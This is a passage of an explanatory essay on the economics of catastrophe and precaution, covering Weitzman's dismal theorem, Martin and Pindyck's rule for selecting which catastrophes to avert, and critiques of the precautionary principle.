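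Minimax regret gives a definite stopping point only after someone has decided which disasters to include. In practice, people leave out some disasters because they seem too unlikely to take seriously, which means making a rough judgement of likelihood before the calculation starts.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weighting disasters by their likelihood keeps far-fetched ones from dominating the calculation only if their probabilities fall fast enough as the losses grow. A list of possible disasters might begin with a 10% chance of losing $1,000 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. If each disaster ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, the next ones add $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on, and the total never exceeds about $111 billion. If each is only ten times less likely, every disaster adds another $100 billion and the total grows without limit.

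The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be like the second list. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, which says that under certain assumptions the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe is infinite. He measured the loss by what an extra unit of consumption would be worth to people in the future, and he made three main assumptions:

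- An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In the usual version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
- Nothing puts a floor under consumption, so the losses can come as close as one likes to total.

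The assumption about the unknown spread gives the distribution a fat tail. The tail is the part that covers extreme outcomes, and Weitzman, unlike Sunstein, calls it fat if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. A bell curve has thin tails, but someone who has to estimate its width from past data must allow for the chance that it is much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Data on ordinary outcomes do little to thin these tails, and extreme events are too rare to supply much data.

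The infinity comes from combining this tail with the other assumptions. As the scale of the disaster grows, its probability falls like one over a power of that scale, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially. An exponential eventually grows faster than any power, so their product grows without limit. More data delays this but cannot prevent it.

Taleb and colleagues also reached an infinite expected loss, but they assumed that one outcome, permanent ruin, is infinitely bad. Pascal's wager relies on an infinite reward in the same way. In Weitzman's theorem every outcome is finitely bad, and the expected loss is infinite because the probabilities of ever worse outcomes shrink too slowly to keep the total finite. His argument is harder to dismiss because a person who thinks that nothing is infinitely bad may still have to accept it.

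Taken literally, Weitzman's dismal theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it consumes to reduce global warming slightly. Weitzman meant the theorem as a warning that an economic model can go badly wrong if it leaves out unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, not as a policy recommendation.

He supported the warning with estimates from climate science. Based on 22 published studies, he put the chance of more than 7°C of warming at 5% if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for gas released from thawing soils and the seabed, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over a couple of centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged in 2021 that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. That judgement does not refute the theorem,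 which concerns what people can infer about outcomes beyond the likely range.

To get a usable number, Weitzman had to limit the loss. He assumed a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation would in effect be dead. He derived this minimum by analogy with the value of a statistical life, which he put at roughly 100 times a year's consumption per person. He supposed that a society, like an individual, would accept some risk of its own ruin for more consumption, though it would presumably demand much more in return than an individual would.

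Weitzman's formulas simplify in the usual case to a willingness to pay a fraction *qV*/(1 + *qV*) of all consumption, where *q* is the chance of ruin and *V* is the value of avoiding it, as a multiple of consumption per person. He gives the result for *V* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.5%, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Value of avoiding ruin (multiple of consumption) | Chance of ruin | Willingness to pay to remove it |
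|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |

As in the virus example, only the product of severity and likelihood matters, so making ruin ten times worse has the same effect as making it ten times more likely. Someone who is sure that the end of civilisation would be a thousand times worse than losing a year's consumption could still reasonably pay either 0.5% or 83% of consumption to prevent it, depending on how likely they think it is.

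The table also shows how much depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from wages in dangerous jobs, but there is no market in which whole societies accept a risk of ruin for money.

### What Nordhaus and Pindyck objected to

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, critiqued the theorem in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the case in a longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

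Nordhaus explains the dismal theorem with building codes for an earthquake zone. Planners might consider every earthquake with at least a 1% chance per year and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They could then include rarer earthquakes, down to 0.1% per year, 0.01% and so on. Normally the recommended distance would soon level off. If the theorem applied, it would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, so there would be no best distance.

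Nordhaus thinks this situation is rare, partly because the theorem assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, if an asteroid might hit the earth and $10 trillion would deflect it, society should pay however small the chance, even if it were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He considers this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

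He also points out that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. (Both of the imaginary lists of disasters above have fat tails, but only one has an infinite total.) To see how fat the tail might be, he looked at output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of at least 15% were common, occurring in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and declines of more than half occurred in about 1%. The worst was in Liberia, where output fell by 89% during the civil war. Even so, the probability of a decline fell quickly enough with its size that he estimated the expected loss would be infinite only if the risk-aversion coefficient were about 4 or more, whereas Weitzman usually assumes 2.

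This is useful evidence about how economies collapse, but weaker evidence about the extreme tail than Nordhaus suggests. Liberia had neighbours, foreign aid and a functioning world economy to trade with afterwards. A collapsed world economy would have none of these, and a record of national slumps from 1950 to 2007 could not include such a collapse. The tail also looked fatter among the very worst declines, though Nordhaus had few of them to study.

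His objection about policy seems stronger. The dismal theorem describes only the expected loss if nothing changes, but a stopping rule depends on how much the next dollar reduces that loss. If no affordable programme could stop the largest asteroids, the chance of being hit by one would be no reason to spend more on the programme, however terrifying it may be. The expected loss could therefore be infinite while the amount worth spending is finite.

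In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2010) disputes the assumption that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. He agrees that it would be worth a great deal to people close to starvation, but argues that its value would still be finite. He suggests a ceiling based on the value of a statistical life, or on some multiple of it if a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing. With any such ceiling, the expected loss is finite even if the tail is fat.

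Pindyck compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, both with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 under the thin-tailed distribution and about 1 in 60 under the fat-tailed one. He assumes that warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level, which is far more damage than in most models. If there is no ceiling on the value of an extra dollar, that dollar is worth on average 13 times as much as in a world without warming under the thin-tailed distribution, and infinitely more under the fat-tailed one.

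We can use his set-up to calculate what happens when the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. In the table, that value stops rising once consumption has fallen by the percentage shown.

| Fall in consumption at which the ceiling applies | Average value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Average value of an extra dollar, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 7 |
| 90% | 12 | 12 |
| 95% | 13 | 20 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
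| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No ceiling | 13 | Infinite |

With a ceiling at 80%, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. This confirms Pindyck's claim that a fat tail does not always justify more spending. With a ceiling at 90%, it hardly matters which distribution is correct.

### Weitzman's reply and the need for a limit

The fat-tail column keeps growing further down the table, which is more or less Weitzman's answer to his critics. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agreed that capping the losses or cutting off the tail removes the infinity. The result is still a large finite number, and its size depends on exactly where the cap or cutoff is set. He also noted that Nordhaus used the same formula for the value of consumption in his own climate model, so if the formula gives unreasonable results in extreme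 cases, Nordhaus's results are in doubt too.

Two years later, in a journal symposium with both critics, Weitzman (2011) made the point again in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calling infinity "a side show". As an example, he valued a statistical life at $10 million, about 200 times the average American income at the time. If there were a 1-in-20 chance that warming would in effect kill humanity, then by a naive calculation each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid it. That figure should be lowered because the disaster would be centuries away, but raised because the death of humanity is worse than the deaths of the individuals alive at the time. He admitted that the example had serious flaws and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to place any upper limit on what people should pay.

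Pindyck and Weitzman therefore disagree less than they seem to. A limit on the loss makes the answer finite, as Pindyck says, but the answer may then depend heavily on the limit, as Weitzman says. A stopping rule needs both a likelihood and a limit on the loss. In most decisions the limit is too obvious to need stating. A house fire, for example, can destroy no more than the house and the people in it. The limit becomes important when people could lose everything they have, because small changes in how they value that loss can change the answer severalfold.

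Researchers can test whether real climate models behave as the theorem predicts. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three widely used models 100,000 times each, with randomly chosen assumptions, to see how the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide was distributed. In two of the models, the tail was thin enough for the average harm to be finite. In the third, the average appeared to be infinite when they gave substantial weight to the distant future. They also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and could not rule the theorem out.

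The two reassuring results are weaker evidence than they look. One of the models draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, which exclude the most extreme cases from the start. Nordhaus's point about policy also has some support. Anthoff and Tol report that Antony Millner found the theorem no longer holds once the model includes cuts in emissions, and that John Horowitz and Andreas Lange found that changes in saving and investment would also prevent the predicted collapse.

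Weitzman thinks the possibility of a fat tail should push policy towards more caution, even if nobody can settle the tail's size. Suppose one adviser says that a homeowner does not need fire insurance because such houses rarely burn down, and an equally credible adviser says that full cover is essential. The homeowner should lean towards buying insurance, because wrongly going without it costs much more than wrongly buying it. For the same reason, a government that gives even odds to a fat tail and a thin one should act more as if the tail were fat. This seems right if the odds are roughly even, but the argument would be much weaker if the fat tail had one chance in a million.

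Severity alone can give a government a reason to spend more, but it can't determine how much. Weitzman conceded that his theorem gives no easy answer to how much catastrophe insurance to buy. As a rough yardstick, he mentioned that the United States was already spending about 3% of its national income on a clean environment. That figure gives some idea of what voters will accept, but a government could reach it and still not know whether the next dollar was worth spending.

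## Which catastrophe to guard against first

Governments face many dangers at once and pay for protection against all of them from the same income, so they need a rule for what to guard against first as well as a rule for when to stop. Someone who knows only how bad each danger is could start with the worst and work down the list until the money runs out.

### Ranking by severity

One problem is that several dangers may tie for first place. In somebody's worst case, an asteroid, an engineered virus and a hostile AI system would each kill everyone. Suppose the chance of extinction this century were 1 in 100 million from the asteroid and 1 in 1,000 from the virus. Removing the threat from the virus would then be worth 100,000 times as much, but a person who considers only severity would have to toss a coin. Such ties are common, because people can extend the story of almost any danger until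 it ends in extinction. (Companies choosing among threats from AI have the same difficulty.)

The order also depends on how people describe the dangers. In the city with three dangers, the dam failure kills 10,000 people and the chemical release kills 1,000. An official who wants money for the chemical plant could instead describe a release that kills 30,000 because it happens on the day of a football final, with the wind blowing towards the stadium. The plant would then rank above the dam, although it is no more dangerous than before. Expected loss is much harder to manipulate in this way. If one release in 1,000 happened on such a day, the average number of deaths per release would rise only from 1,000 to 1,029.

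Grouping has a similar effect. If the city had ten chemical plants, officials could list them as ten dangers that could kill 1,000 people each, or as one danger, "chemical accidents", that could kill 10,000, as many as the dam. Expected deaths would be 0.1 a year for each plant and 1 a year for the group. Protecting the group would cost ten times as much as protecting one plant, so lives saved per dollar would be the same.

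Even with an agreed list, a city that ranks catastrophes by severity can spend its money on the wrong one. This would happen under the first set of likelihoods, where a heat wave is far more likely than a dam failure. The cost of prevention can also change which catastrophe should come first. Under the second set, a dam failure is both deadlier and more likely than a chemical release, but a $100,000 valve that prevented the release would save one expected life per million dollars, compared with only half a life for the dam measure.

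In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities. It also faces an equal number of hazards with known probabilities, from 1% to 90%, and outcomes that range from bad to extremely bad but not catastrophic. It can eliminate any hazard at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends heavily on the catastrophic hazards, and removing even one may leave no money for the others, including an extremely bad one with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein concludes that following maximin could be enough to condemn such a society to real poverty.

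Suppose each of ten hazards would end humanity, and the society could afford to remove only nine. A strict follower of maximin might even spend nothing, as with the laboratory's seals, because the worst case would still be the end of humanity.

Sunstein finds indirect support for a compromise in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's research on how people want to distribute goods. Most participants wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could similarly guarantee some basic protection against catastrophes and spend the rest of its budget where it does the most good, but it would still have to decide which catastrophes the guarantee covered.

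### Two catastrophes that are each worth averting

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a government can be wrong to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost, even if it knows the likelihoods and costs. This can happen when protection is expensive enough to reduce a whole society's standard of living.

Their simplest example has two periods, today and the future. Consumption is 1 in both periods if nothing goes wrong. Two catastrophes will certainly happen in the future unless society averts them, and each halves future consumption, so it falls to 1/2 after one and 1/4 after both. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), so a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

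If society averts neither catastrophe, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one for free would raise welfare to −1 − 2 = −3, and averting both for free would raise it to −1 − 1 = −2. Giving up a share *w* of consumption in both periods divides these numbers by 1 − *w*. The willingness to pay to avert one catastrophe is therefore 40% of consumption, because −3/(1 − 0.4) = −5, the same welfare as averting neither. The willingness to pay to avert both is 60%, which is less than twice 40%.

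Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, and that the second 35% comes out of what remains after the first.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe alone passes a cost-benefit test, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to do so and the cost is 35%. Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. After averting one, society would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

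This happens partly because each catastrophe makes averting the other more valuable. If only one catastrophe existed, society would pay 33% to avert it. The threat of a second, which economists call a background risk, raises this to 40%, because people who may become poor anyway have more to fear from a further loss. Averting one catastrophe removes the background risk that made averting the other more valuable, and it also leaves society with less money.

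Both catastrophes are certain in this example. If their severity stayed the same but each had an independent 50% chance of happening, welfare would be −3.25 with neither averted and −3.85 with one averted, so society should avert neither. At a cost of 35%, averting one is worthwhile only if each is more than about 83% likely.

### The selection rule

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen repeatedly. Each type has an arrival rate, which is the average number of times it strikes per year, and every strike permanently reduces consumption by a random fraction. For each type, Martin and Pindyck use the willingness to pay to avert it (*w*) and the cost of averting it (*τ*), both as a permanent share of consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of *η*, they convert these into a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

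*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1

*K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

When *η* is 2, these simplify to *w*/(1 − *w*) and *τ*/(1 − *τ*). The rule is to choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of all the *B*s in the set) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s in the set)

Averting no catastrophes scores 1. When *η* is 2, a score of 1.2 means society is as well off as it would be if it averted none and consumed 20% more forever.

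Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Costs multiply because each programme takes a share of what the others have left. Benefits add because each catastrophe contributes separately to the total danger, by an amount equal to its arrival rate multiplied by a measure of its severity:

*B* = *λ·s/D*

Here *λ* is the arrival rate and *s* is the severity. When *η* is 2, *s* is the average proportional rise in 1/consumption after a strike, so a catastrophe that always halved consumption would have an *s* of 1. *D* is the same for every catastrophe on the list and depends on all their arrival rates and severities. Someone who knew every *s* but no *λ* could not calculate any of the benefits.

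If society is already going to avert one catastrophe, it should avert a second only if the second's *B/K* is greater than 1 plus the first's *B*. Suppose *η* is 3, and society would pay 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20% to avert the second. Averting the second costs 10% of consumption. Once society has averted the first, averting the second is worth only 4.3% of the consumption that remains, so society should not avert it.

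Two rules can simplify the choice. Society should never avert a catastrophe if doing so costs more than it would be willing to pay. And if it should avert one catastrophe, it should also avert any other that would bring a larger benefit to avert and cost less. If these rules don't settle the choice, society may have to compare every possible combination, of which there are 128 for seven catastrophes.

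### Leaving the largest benefit alone

Martin and Pindyck show that the natural approach of averting the catastrophe that matters most, and then considering the rest, can go wrong with only three catastrophes. When *η* is 2, society would pay 50% of consumption to avert catastrophe A, which costs 33% to avert. It would pay 37.5% to avert B or C, each of which costs 20% to avert.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of benefits | Product of costs | Score |
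|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| A only | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| B and C | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose A. A society that started with A would then add B and stop, with a score of 1.39. But it would do best to avert only B and C. Averting both takes 36% of consumption, slightly more than averting A, and brings a larger total benefit. After paying for them, averting A would not be worth another third of society's consumption.

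Ranking by the ratio of benefit to cost would have worked here, since *B/K* is 2.4 for B and C and only 2 for A. But this ranking can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give a case of two catastrophes, with ratios of 20 and 9, in which society should avert only the one with the lower ratio. The case is extreme, because averting that catastrophe would take 80% of consumption if *η* were 2.

Small catastrophes can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical dangers, and would pay 2% of consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each costs 1.5%. It should stop after averting 17 of them if *η* is 2, and after six if *η* is 4.

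The choice of which catastrophes to avert can also change back and forth as people become more averse to risk. Martin and Pindyck drew random costs and benefits for eight catastrophes, including one nicknamed "doomsday". When *η*, which measures risk aversion, was 5, it was best to avert only doomsday. When *η* was 4 or 3, it was best to avert other catastrophes but not doomsday. At somewhat lower values, doomsday was worth averting again.

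Regrouping catastrophes causes fewer problems in this model than in a ranking by severity. If an analyst merges nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism into "terrorism", their arrival rates add and the total danger stays the same. The decision changes only if one programme, such as better intelligence, can prevent both kinds of attack for less than two separate programmes would cost.

These results depend on protection being expensive. The ordinary rule, to avert every catastrophe where the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost, works well when the programmes are few and small compared with the economy, so the city council can safely use it. The rule is also exactly right when *η* is 1, or when both the catastrophes and the cost of averting them reduce the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck consider that last assumption less reasonable than their own.

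### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers. The table lists them from most to least severe, measured by the average loss of consumption when they occur.

| Catastrophe | Average loss | Arrivals per year | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay (*η* = 2) | Avert? (*η* = 2) | Willingness to pay (*η* = 4) | Avert? (*η* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
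| Climate catastrophe | 20% | 0.004 | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Mega-virus | 17.5% | 0.02 | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 5.5% | 0.04 | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 0.04 | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 1% | 0.17 | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 1% | 0.14 | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 0.03 | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

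Averting any one of the seven catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should not avert all seven, whether *η* is 2 or 4. When *η* is 2, it should protect itself against floods but not against the climate catastrophe, the most severe of the seven, even though floods do a twentieth as much damage on average. When *η* is 4, the climate catastrophe becomes worth averting because very large losses count for much more.

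The climate catastrophe and the mega-virus are about equally severe, but the virus occurs five times as often and costs half as much to avert. When *η* is 2, a society that could avert only one catastrophe would gain the equivalent of about 17% of consumption by averting the virus, but less than 1% by averting the most severe catastrophe.

Background risk also affects how much society would pay to avert a catastrophe. In *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) calculated this amount for each catastrophe if the other six did not exist. When *η* is 4, the figure for nuclear terrorism falls from 14.1% to 3.7%. When *η* is 2, the figure for the climate catastrophe falls from 4.8% to 3.3%, which is less than the cost of averting it.

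Martin and Pindyck stress that their inputs are rough. Only floods, storms and earthquakes have a long statistical record, covering 196 countries from 1970 to 2008. Even in that record, only the very largest disasters had a statistically significant effect on a country's output ten years later, so the average loss of 1% is partly guesswork. They based the virus on the Spanish flu of 1918–1919 and took "a best guess" at what it would cost to avert another such pandemic. For the climate catastrophe, they chose a loss in the middle of published estimates, which ran from 10% to 30%, and assumed that averting the catastrophe would cost twice as much as complying with the Kyoto Protocol.

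The arrival rates are especially uncertain. One expert put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years at about 50%, while others put it at around 5%. Martin and Pindyck averaged the two implied rates. If the lower estimate is right, society should pay only about 1.1% of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism when *η* is 2. Averting it costs 3%, so society should drop it from the list.

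The climate result is even more sensitive to its assumptions. Martin and Pindyck assumed a 20% chance of a climate catastrophe within 50 or 60 years. Raising that to about 24%, with everything else unchanged, would make the catastrophe worth averting when *η* is 2. They also assumed a constant arrival rate, although they thought the rate was more likely to rise over time.

The model also treats every loss as permanent, which seems too pessimistic for an ordinary flood. It mixes geographic scales, combining disaster rates for an average country with terrorism estimates for the United States and a worldwide pandemic. And it leaves out nuclear war, asteroids and other much less likely disasters that would probably top a list ordered by severity.

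The model cannot handle very fat tails either. With these inputs, the expected loss from the climate catastrophe becomes infinite when *η* reaches 5, the difficulty Weitzman described, and the model can no longer rank anything.

The exact list therefore deserves little confidence, but a slightly wrong list may not matter much. On these figures, averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best set would cost society the equivalent of about 1% of consumption when *η* is 2 and about 2% when *η* is 4. The case for averting the mega-virus is much stronger than the case for or against averting storms.

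### Counting lost lives

The 2015 model measures every catastrophe as a loss of consumption, and converts deaths from a virus into an equivalent loss. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) treats deaths directly, using the value of a statistical life, which it takes to be seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. When *η* is 2, an event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as one that reduces everyone's consumption by 26%.

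One analysis covers two kinds of catastrophe, pandemics and economic slumps. If *η* is 3 and a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, society should be willing to give up about 9.5% of consumption to avert pandemics. About two-fifths of that comes from the background risk of slumps. If pandemics are twice as frequent and slumps are more damaging, the figure rises to 18%. Most of the increase comes from the higher likelihood of pandemics, since doubling their arrival rate alone raises the figure to 16.5%.

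Counting deaths also complicates the selection rule. A deadly catastrophe divides the population into survivors and the dead, and the benefits of averting different catastrophes no longer simply add up. Society has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of catastrophes it might avert. Its willingness to pay to avert two catastrophes is still less than the sum of its willingness to pay to avert each one alone.

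The choice of which to avert can now depend on the price of a life. In their 2017 work, Martin and Pindyck compared nuclear terrorism, which they treated as a purely economic catastrophe, with a virus that kills 5% of the population on average. Averting either one costs 5% of consumption, and these results are for *η* = 4:

| Assumptions | Willingness to pay, nuclear terrorism | Willingness to pay, virus | Avert |
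|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.3% | 10.2% | Both |
| A life is worth 3 times lifetime consumption instead of 7 | 5.6% | 4.9% | Nuclear terrorism only |
| The population stays constant instead of growing by 2% a year | 4.5% | 7.8% | Virus only |
| The virus never arrives | 5.0% | 0% | Nuclear terrorism only |

In the last row the virus would be just as deadly as in the base case, and averting it is worth nothing.

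Adding up the values of statistical lives is doubtful when many people could die. Martin and Pindyck note that the value they use for one life puts the population of the United States at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. The value per life comes from people's choices about small risks, so it probably overstates what a society would pay to save a large part of its population. Even if a life is valued at only two or three times lifetime consumption, society would be willing to pay between 4% and 9% of consumption to avert pandemics.

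This supports their view that the United States should spend far more on preventing pandemics. Suppose that a life is worth only three times lifetime consumption and that pandemics arrive every 500 years instead of every 50. It would still be worth paying up to about 0.5% of consumption, or roughly $65 billion a year at 2018 levels, to remove the risk completely. The entire 2018 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was about $8 billion.

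## When the precaution has a worst case of its own

In the examples so far, precautions have cost only money. Some precautions also create a new danger, which may be as bad as the old one. Reasoning from severity alone then supports refusing the precaution as strongly as taking it. Philosophers know this problem best from Pascal's argument for believing in God.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

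The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who died in 1662, argued that people should bet on God's existence even if they think it unlikely. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out his argument in roughly this form:

1. If God exists, a person who bets on God receives an infinite reward. Every other outcome is finite.
2. A rational person gives God's existence some probability above zero.
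3. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value.
4. Therefore, a rational person bets on God.

Because the reward is infinite, Pascal can argue almost entirely from the size of the stakes, however small the probability.

The many-gods objection is that Pascal considered only one god. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) describe another, who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who take Pascal's advice and form beliefs to avoid future harm.

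| | Pascal's God exists | The god of evidence exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe as a precaution | Infinite reward | Infinite punishment | Small cost |
| Follow the evidence | No reward | Infinite reward | No cost |

A Christian could sensibly reply that Pascal's God is much more likely than the other one, but this relies on likelihood, and it doesn't help while the stakes are infinite. Hájek and Jackson explain that a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on God also has an infinite expected reward, and so does a person who will bet only if they win a lottery with a million tickets. Taleb and colleagues face the same problem when they treat permanent ruin as infinitely bad. If both a precaution and its absence carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss.

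### Manson's argument against the catastrophe principle

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson applied the many-gods objection to precaution. According to Turner and Hartzell, he found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. A damage condition specifies what kind of harm matters, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what they should do about it. In the version that he called the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and the link only has to be possible for all anyone knows. His argument against it goes roughly like this:

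1. Suppose that people must take a remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe.
2. The remedy is also something people do, and it too might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe.
3. By the same principle, people must therefore avoid the remedy.
4. A principle that requires people both to take a remedy and to avoid it gives them no reason to choose either.

*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) repeats Manson's example. Unchecked greenhouse gas emissions might cause a climate catastrophe. But cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring to power militarist governments that might start a nuclear war.

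A defender could add an exception for remedies that might themselves cause a catastrophe. But if a bare possibility is enough to trigger it, the exception will apply to every remedy, and the principle will never recommend anything.

None of this shows that cutting emissions is unwise. Rendall points out that the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so probabilities matter again. He thinks high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to impoverish the world permanently, so he favours strong action.

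A short formula shows what the comparison requires. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of one catastrophe from *p* to *p′*, but raises the probability of another from *q* to *q′*. If the losses are *L* and *M*, the precaution is worthwhile when

(*p* − *p′*)·*L* > *C* + (*q′* − *q*)·*M*

If the two catastrophes are equally bad and *C* is small by comparison, severity cancels out, and the precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of one catastrophe by more than it raises the probability of the other. For example, a precaution that lowered the chance of a climate catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% and raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.01 percentage points would remove 50 times as much risk as it added.

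### Sunstein's paralysis argument

The principle Manson criticizes calls for precaution whenever harm is merely possible, and few governments would adopt it. Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to principles that some people do want to adopt. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, agreed that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

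Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no directions at all". In the cases that matter, every option creates some risk to health or the environment, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die of the disease it treats. Genetically modified crops might damage wild plants and insects, and a ban on them might leave more people hungry. If the principle forbids every option that carries a risk, it forbids the crops, the ban and anything in between.

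Sunstein then asks why so many people believe that the principle guides them. Some use it strategically, such as European farmers who want to keep out American competitors. For everyone else, he offers five explanations:

- People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what they would lose without it.
- They believe that nature is basically kind and that danger comes mostly from human interference.
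- They worry about dangers that come to mind easily. Air travel frightens many people, while heat waves get little attention.
- They concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability.
- They look at one problem at a time and miss the wider effects of regulating it.

These habits would explain why a person sees only one of two dangers, but they don't show that the person has picked the wrong one. Someone who fears a new pesticide because it is unnatural may still be right that it is dangerous.

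The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by the economist Alan Randall, who thinks Sunstein is attacking a principle hardly anyone holds. Randall says that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Limiting the principle to severe harms doesn't help when both options could end in catastrophe. In the dispute over an AI pause, for example, each side says this could happen under the other's policy. Randall's point about unequal dangers is better, but applying it requires comparing how large and how likely the dangers are.

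### The Iraq war as a precaution

People usually associate the precautionary principle with environmentalists. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, found the same reasoning in the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy called for action against threats "before they are fully formed" and said that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", which refers to severity but not likelihood. Stern and Wiener compare such statements with one by Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, who said that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down.

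The burden of proof moved as well. A country claiming self-defence has traditionally had to show that it has been attacked or soon will be. In the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi chemical, biological or nuclear weapons before they authorised further action. By early 2003, the American and British governments were arguing that Saddam Hussein had to prove that he had no such weapons. This is very hard to prove, because inspectors could always have missed a warehouse.

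Stern and Wiener describe two mistakes a government can make. It can ignore a real threat, which is a false negative, or treat a harmless situation as a threat, which is a false positive. Policies that make a surprise attack less likely generally make a needless war more likely. Precautions can also create new dangers, which Stern and Wiener call countervailing risks.

The Iraq war was a precaution against a threat that turned out to be false, and it caused severe harm of its own. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people, and the group that became Islamic State grew in the disorder.

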